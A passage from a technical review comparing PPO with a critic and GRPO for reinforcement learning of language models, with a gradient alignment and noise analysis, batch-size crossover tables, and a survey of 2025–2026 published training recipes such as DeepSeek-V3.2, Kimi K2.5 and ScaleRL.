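| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
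| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The Pendulum task is to swing a pole up and balance it. The terminal agents completed tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests scored the results. To make the control tasks more like the language tasks, Wei and colleagues added up the reward and gave it only at the end of each episode.

PPO and GRPO used the same objective but estimated advantages differently. PPO used length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. On a long rollout, these settings give the observed reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first action, so PPO relies more on the critic's later predictions when $\alpha$ is smaller.

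### Alignment and noise scale

Common optimisers largely ignore a gradient's length, so Wei and colleagues asked how closely the direction of each method's gradient matches that of the true policy gradient. They describe each method with two numbers. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient. Noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from one rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

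With $B$ rollouts per batch, the noise cancels on average, so the batch gradient's component along the true gradient averages $c$ times the length of the average gradient. But the noise makes the batch gradient longer, multiplying its mean squared length by $1+\nu/B$. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch removes noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Dr. GRPO has an alignment of 1, because including a response's own reward in the group average shortens the gradient without turning it. PPO's critic can reduce noise, but its errors lower the alignment when $\lambda$ is below 1. If PPO leads at small batches for this reason, setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

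$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}$$

The subscripts stand for PPO and GRPO. For a worked example, give GRPO an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, close to the value measured on HalfCheetah with 200 actions. The PPO figures are invented. One version relies heavily on the critic ($c = 0.9$, $\nu = 1{,}000$) and the other lightly ($c = 0.99$, $\nu = 2{,}000$):

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
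|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | **0.27** | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | **0.64** | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 | **0.90** |
| 100,000 | **0.981** | 0.896 | 0.980 |

GRPO overtakes the first version at (0.81 × 4,000 − 1,000)/0.19, or about 11,800 rollouts, and the second at about 96,500. By then GRPO and the second version are so close that they would probably tie in a training run.

Longer tasks should move the crossover to larger batches. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the basic policy gradient is at most proportional to the number of actions, because each action adds its own random direction. Measured noise scales for GRPO rose with task length, from 13 to 533 on Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 55 rollouts on the shortest Pendulum task and 17,200 on the longest HalfCheetah task, according to the formula.

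Wei and colleagues checked the formula against a reference gradient from about two million rollouts. Its median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's between updates 500 and 5,000, as expected. PPO's noise was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise.

### Where GRPO caught up

The next table shows how large the batch had to be before GRPO led, or before PPO stopped leading. A method leads if it is ahead by more than twice the standard error of the difference.

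| Task | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
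| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

PPO generally led at small batches, and GRPO caught up later on longer and more complex tasks. HalfCheetah with 200 actions and $\alpha = 0.1$ is an exception, since PPO lost its lead at only 256 rollouts. The test scores on the language tasks follow the same pattern:

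| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | PPO, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | PPO, $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
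| Terminal agents, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$) scored almost the same as $\alpha = 1.5$. The choice may matter more for language models. In Venkatraman and colleagues' test with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward.

### What the critic costs

A critic reduces the number of rollouts needed but requires its own training. For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours rather than 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared. Even with all of that pretraining included, PPO would use less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts per batch, the two methods scored about the same, and GRPO used 18–29% less computation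 than PPO. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per batch had the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

The estimates also exclude the CPUs that run the agents' commands. Their cost grows roughly with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour small batches, where critics do best.

### How far the comparison reaches

The theory fits the control experiments best, because each update there used fresh data and took a fixed-length step along the gradient. The language-model experiments used partly outdated rollouts and AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. Wei and colleagues didn't measure alignment or noise scale in those experiments. The terminal results come from one training seed, so their error bars cover only variation across repeated evaluations. Mathematics and terminal tasks also differ in many ways besides length.

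The study's PPO may not have been the best available, because it still normalised advantages over each batch, which BPCO advises against. But its critics received reference answers or the hidden tests. In mathematics, removing that information changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points, even though at the last token the critic with the answer explained 97% of the variation in reward and the critic without it explained 53%. By the last token there are no decisions left to improve, and near the start of a response the two critics were almost equally accurate.

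Both language models were small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, but critics have also helped much larger ones. Shen and colleagues compared S3AC with an improved version of GRPO, using groups of responses for both. S3AC raised the average score from 76.4 to 80.5 on a 35-billion-parameter model and from 85.1 to 87.3 on one with 397 billion. Some of the gain on the smaller model came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. On the larger model, S3AC chose prompts uniformly. With one rollout per prompt, S3AC reached 80.9 on the 35-billion-parameter model, while two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined.

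## What large published training runs kept, 2025–2026

Most companies that publish their methods for training reasoning models still don't use a critic. DeepSeek described its methods in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot AI did so in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). At Meta, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested many of the common training choices and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their paper, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also summarises the recipes behind MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral.

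| Run | Source of the baseline | Limit on updates | KL penalty | Entropy control | Reuse of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | Group | CISPO's capped weight | None | CISPO keeps the gradients of rare tokens | 16 updates per batch |
| Magistral | Group | Clipping with DAPO's higher upper limit | None | The higher upper limit | Responses continue across updates |
| NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* | Group | Clipping with a higher upper limit | Very small, with a reference model that changes | The higher upper limit | Several updates per batch |
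| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | Group | CISPO's capped weight | None | No term in the objective | Data up to 8 updates old |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Group | PPO clipping, plus masking of some responses | In the loss; weak or absent for mathematics | Not stated | Several updates per batch |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Group | Token masking, plus a penalty for leaving the previous policy | None | Not stated | Data from the previous policy; number of updates not stated |
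| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialist models | Group | GRPO, with settings close to earlier DeepSeek models | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated |

ByteDance is the main exception in using a critic. Khatri and colleagues note that it trained large mixture-of-experts models in 2025 with VAPO, its PPO variant that includes a critic.

Alibaba trained Qwen3, also from 2025, using GRPO with off-policy updates and tuned entropy schedules. Training on only 3,995 problems raised its largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes most of its changes to GRPO as standard in recent open systems. Mellum2's training uses PPO's clipping to limit weight changes and IcePop to handle the mismatch between the generation and training software.

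### DeepSeek's corrections to GRPO

DeepSeek kept GRPO's KL penalty but corrected its gradient. The original version puts the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which leaves out the effect of the policy on which tokens come up. DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies the estimator by the probability ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(u-1-\ln u),\qquad u=\frac{\rho}{\pi_\theta}$$

Differentiating the ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. In the earlier example with two actions, $k_3$ gave a gradient of 0.400 when placed in the loss and −0.202 when placed in the reward. The corrected version gives their sum, 0.198, which is the true gradient.

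The correction also prevents extreme updates. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy has lowered it to 0.1%. The original penalty pushes the token back up with a weight of 499. With the correction and a ratio of 1, the weight is ln 500, or about 6.2. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that performance in mathematics could improve with a weak penalty or none.

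A second change drops a whole response if its advantage is negative and its tokens have become much less likely, on average, since the model wrote it. DeepSeek measures this against the probabilities from the software that generated the response, so the test covers both weight updates and numerical mismatch. The rule resembles the smallest restriction that prevented collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments, though theirs blocked single tokens rather than whole responses. DeepSeek reports that the rule stabilised some training runs, but gives no figures.

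DeepSeek also removed a mismatch between sampling and training probabilities. Developers often exclude the least likely tokens when generating text. If the remaining tokens hold 95% of the probability, rescaling divides each of their probabilities by 0.95, so every ratio of training to sampling probability is 0.95 before any update. For V3.2, DeepSeek recorded which tokens were available and applied the same restriction during training. It also reused the expert routes used during generation, a practice it adopted with a model released in March 2025 and considers crucial for stability.

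DeepSeek-V3.2's published objective removes only one of the two biases that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. It no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but it still divides by the length of each response. Kimi K2.5 and Mellum2 instead divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight.

### A penalty from 2017 in Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5's objective subtracts $\tau\,(\ln \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})^2$ for each token, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is twice the $k_2$ estimator, so on fresh data it has the same gradient as a KL penalty with a coefficient of $2\tau$. Like the KL penalties in the original PPO paper, it limits how far the policy moves in a single round of updates, but it does not keep the model near its starting point.

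The Kimi team also drops the gradient of any token whose probability ratio leaves a fixed band, whether its advantage is positive or negative. This includes tokens in wrong answers whose ratios have risen above the band, which PPO doesn't clip. The team found this masking essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

### Training specialists and merging them

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for a single model. It then trained that model on reasoning, agent and general tasks together in one reinforcement-learning stage.

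For V4, DeepSeek still trained the specialists with GRPO but replaced the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This is the divergence from the KL penalty, with specialists in place of the reference model and no reward. DeepSeek used more than ten of them.

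Earlier work estimated this divergence from the sampled tokens alone and used the result as an advantage in ordinary reinforcement-learning code. DeepSeek found that this made the gradient noisy and often destabilised training, so it compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead. DeepSeek also says that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixing tasks in one reinforcement-learning stage.

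Moonshot AI seems to have moved in the same direction. Its newest open model has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). A public implementation of the model's technical report includes nine experts for different combinations of domain and reasoning effort, as well as on-policy distillation from several teachers.

### Responses written by several versions of the policy

Many recent systems generate responses and update the policy at the same time. Mellum2's training software takes batches from a buffer that fills continuously. For *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu developed asynchronous algorithms for training agents on long tasks. It had used repeated self-distillation and rewards for final outcomes with the earlier GLM-4.5.

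Some systems update the policy in the middle of a response, so the newest policy continues text that an older one began. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) describes two versions of this approach. The software can either recompute the model's stored intermediate results for the earlier text, which takes extra time, or keep the outdated ones. Either way, no single old policy generated the whole response.

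ScaleRL trains on responses generated by earlier versions of the policy, streaming them in as training continues. Khatri and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, which makes several policy updates on each finished batch. Streaming learned considerably faster because the GPUs spent less time waiting and the data stayed closer to the current policy. It worked equally well whether the data could be up to four or up to eight updates old.

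### ScaleRL's 400,000 GPU-hours

Reports on individual models rarely measure what each training choice contributed. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study this. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero on older chips. Many of their other runs used 80 GPUs for up to 16,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days.

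They measured progress on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that gives half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

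An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, excluding the first 1,500, predicted that the share of problems solved would level off at 0.645. It closely matched the results from the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours. Fitted to the same data, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the first 5,000 GPU-hours were excluded instead, the power law's predicted ceiling fell from 1.0 to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

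The next table gives the fitted ceilings for several runs. The last two columns show how much of its total gain each run had achieved by a given point, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Gain by 4,000 GPU-hours | Gain by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 responses per batch, about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 70% | 97% |
| 512 responses per batch | 0.605 | 65% | 96% |
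| 2,048 responses per batch | 0.645 | 15% | 66% |
| Responses of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 12% | 66% |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 48% | 90% |

Three repeats of the standard run showed an error margin of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the gains from larger batches, longer responses and a larger model are probably real. Larger batches and longer responses also slow early progress, so a team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would probably reject both.

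### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested algorithmic choices in two rounds. The first changed one choice at a time in a recipe close to GRPO, with DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty, and ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours:

- **Higher ceiling, large effect.** Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it substantially.
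- **Higher ceiling, smaller effect.** It helped to leave out questions whose responses all got the same reward, to retire questions once the model solved them 90% of the time, and to average the loss over each prompt's tokens.
- **Mostly faster learning.** Streaming reached a similar ceiling sooner. An appendix to the paper credits it with a higher ceiling too.
- **Little difference.** Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all gave similar results.

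The second round combined the best choices and undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Undoing any of seven choices, including the 32-bit output layer and CISPO, left the ceiling within the error margin and mainly slowed learning. The steepness $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the two curves had the same midpoint, reaching 90% of the gain would take 3.0 times the midpoint's compute with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO.

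The second round is better evidence about ceilings because the runs were four times as long. In the first round, the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit cut off more than 10% of responses, so its low fitted ceiling may partly reflect that instability. Some choices probably solve the same problem, since CISPO tolerates numerical errors that the 32-bit layer reduces. The 32-bit layer still improved results on the larger mixture-of-experts model with all the other choices in place.

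CISPO was also easier to tune. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the performance ceiling. GSPO's published clipping band worked poorly and had to be widened about tenfold. Several GSPO runs then diverged, and on the larger model restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help. These results conflict with the Alibaba team's report that GSPO stabilises mixture-of-experts training, and with Mao and colleagues' finding that CISPO collapsed on such a model. ScaleRL's 32-bit output layer may explain why CISPO stayed stable in its runs.

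In ScaleRL, entropy followed nearly the same path in runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses, but the larger batch did much better on downstream tests, so entropy alone doesn't predict performance, although Cui and colleagues' law might suggest it does. Varying the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total fixed barely changed the curves, whose ceilings were between 0.585 and 0.610. This slightly weakens the suspicion that SAO and BPCO beat group methods only because they saw more distinct prompts, although ScaleRL never tried a single response per prompt.

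None of the experiments included a critic or a KL penalty, so they can't show whether either would raise the ceiling.

### Ceilings that most runs never reach

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat top of the S-curve usually appears only late, after far more computation than most groups can afford. Several studies from 2026 instead fit a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computation:

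$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

The two formulas are compatible because the middle of the S-curve is nearly straight. At ScaleRL's standard settings, each doubling of computation near the midpoint adds about a third of the total gain. Both formulas fitted the later study's data well, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to twice the computation, but they were less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

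A team whose runs end while the curve is still a straight line can tell which recipe learns faster, but has little evidence about which would finish higher, because a straight line doesn't show where performance will level off.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI's o1 models showed that large-scale reinforcement learning could greatly improve long reasoning, but Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained them. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning computation from o1 to its successor, o3. OpenAI and Anthropic published PPO settings in 2022, but those were for models trained on human preferences and don't show what either company now uses for reasoning.

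The table of recipes covers only published practice and has no row for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, any of which could be using a critic.

Alibaba has also not released open weights for its top Qwen models since late 2025. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company described Qwen3.7-Max's reinforcement learning only at a high level and did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.
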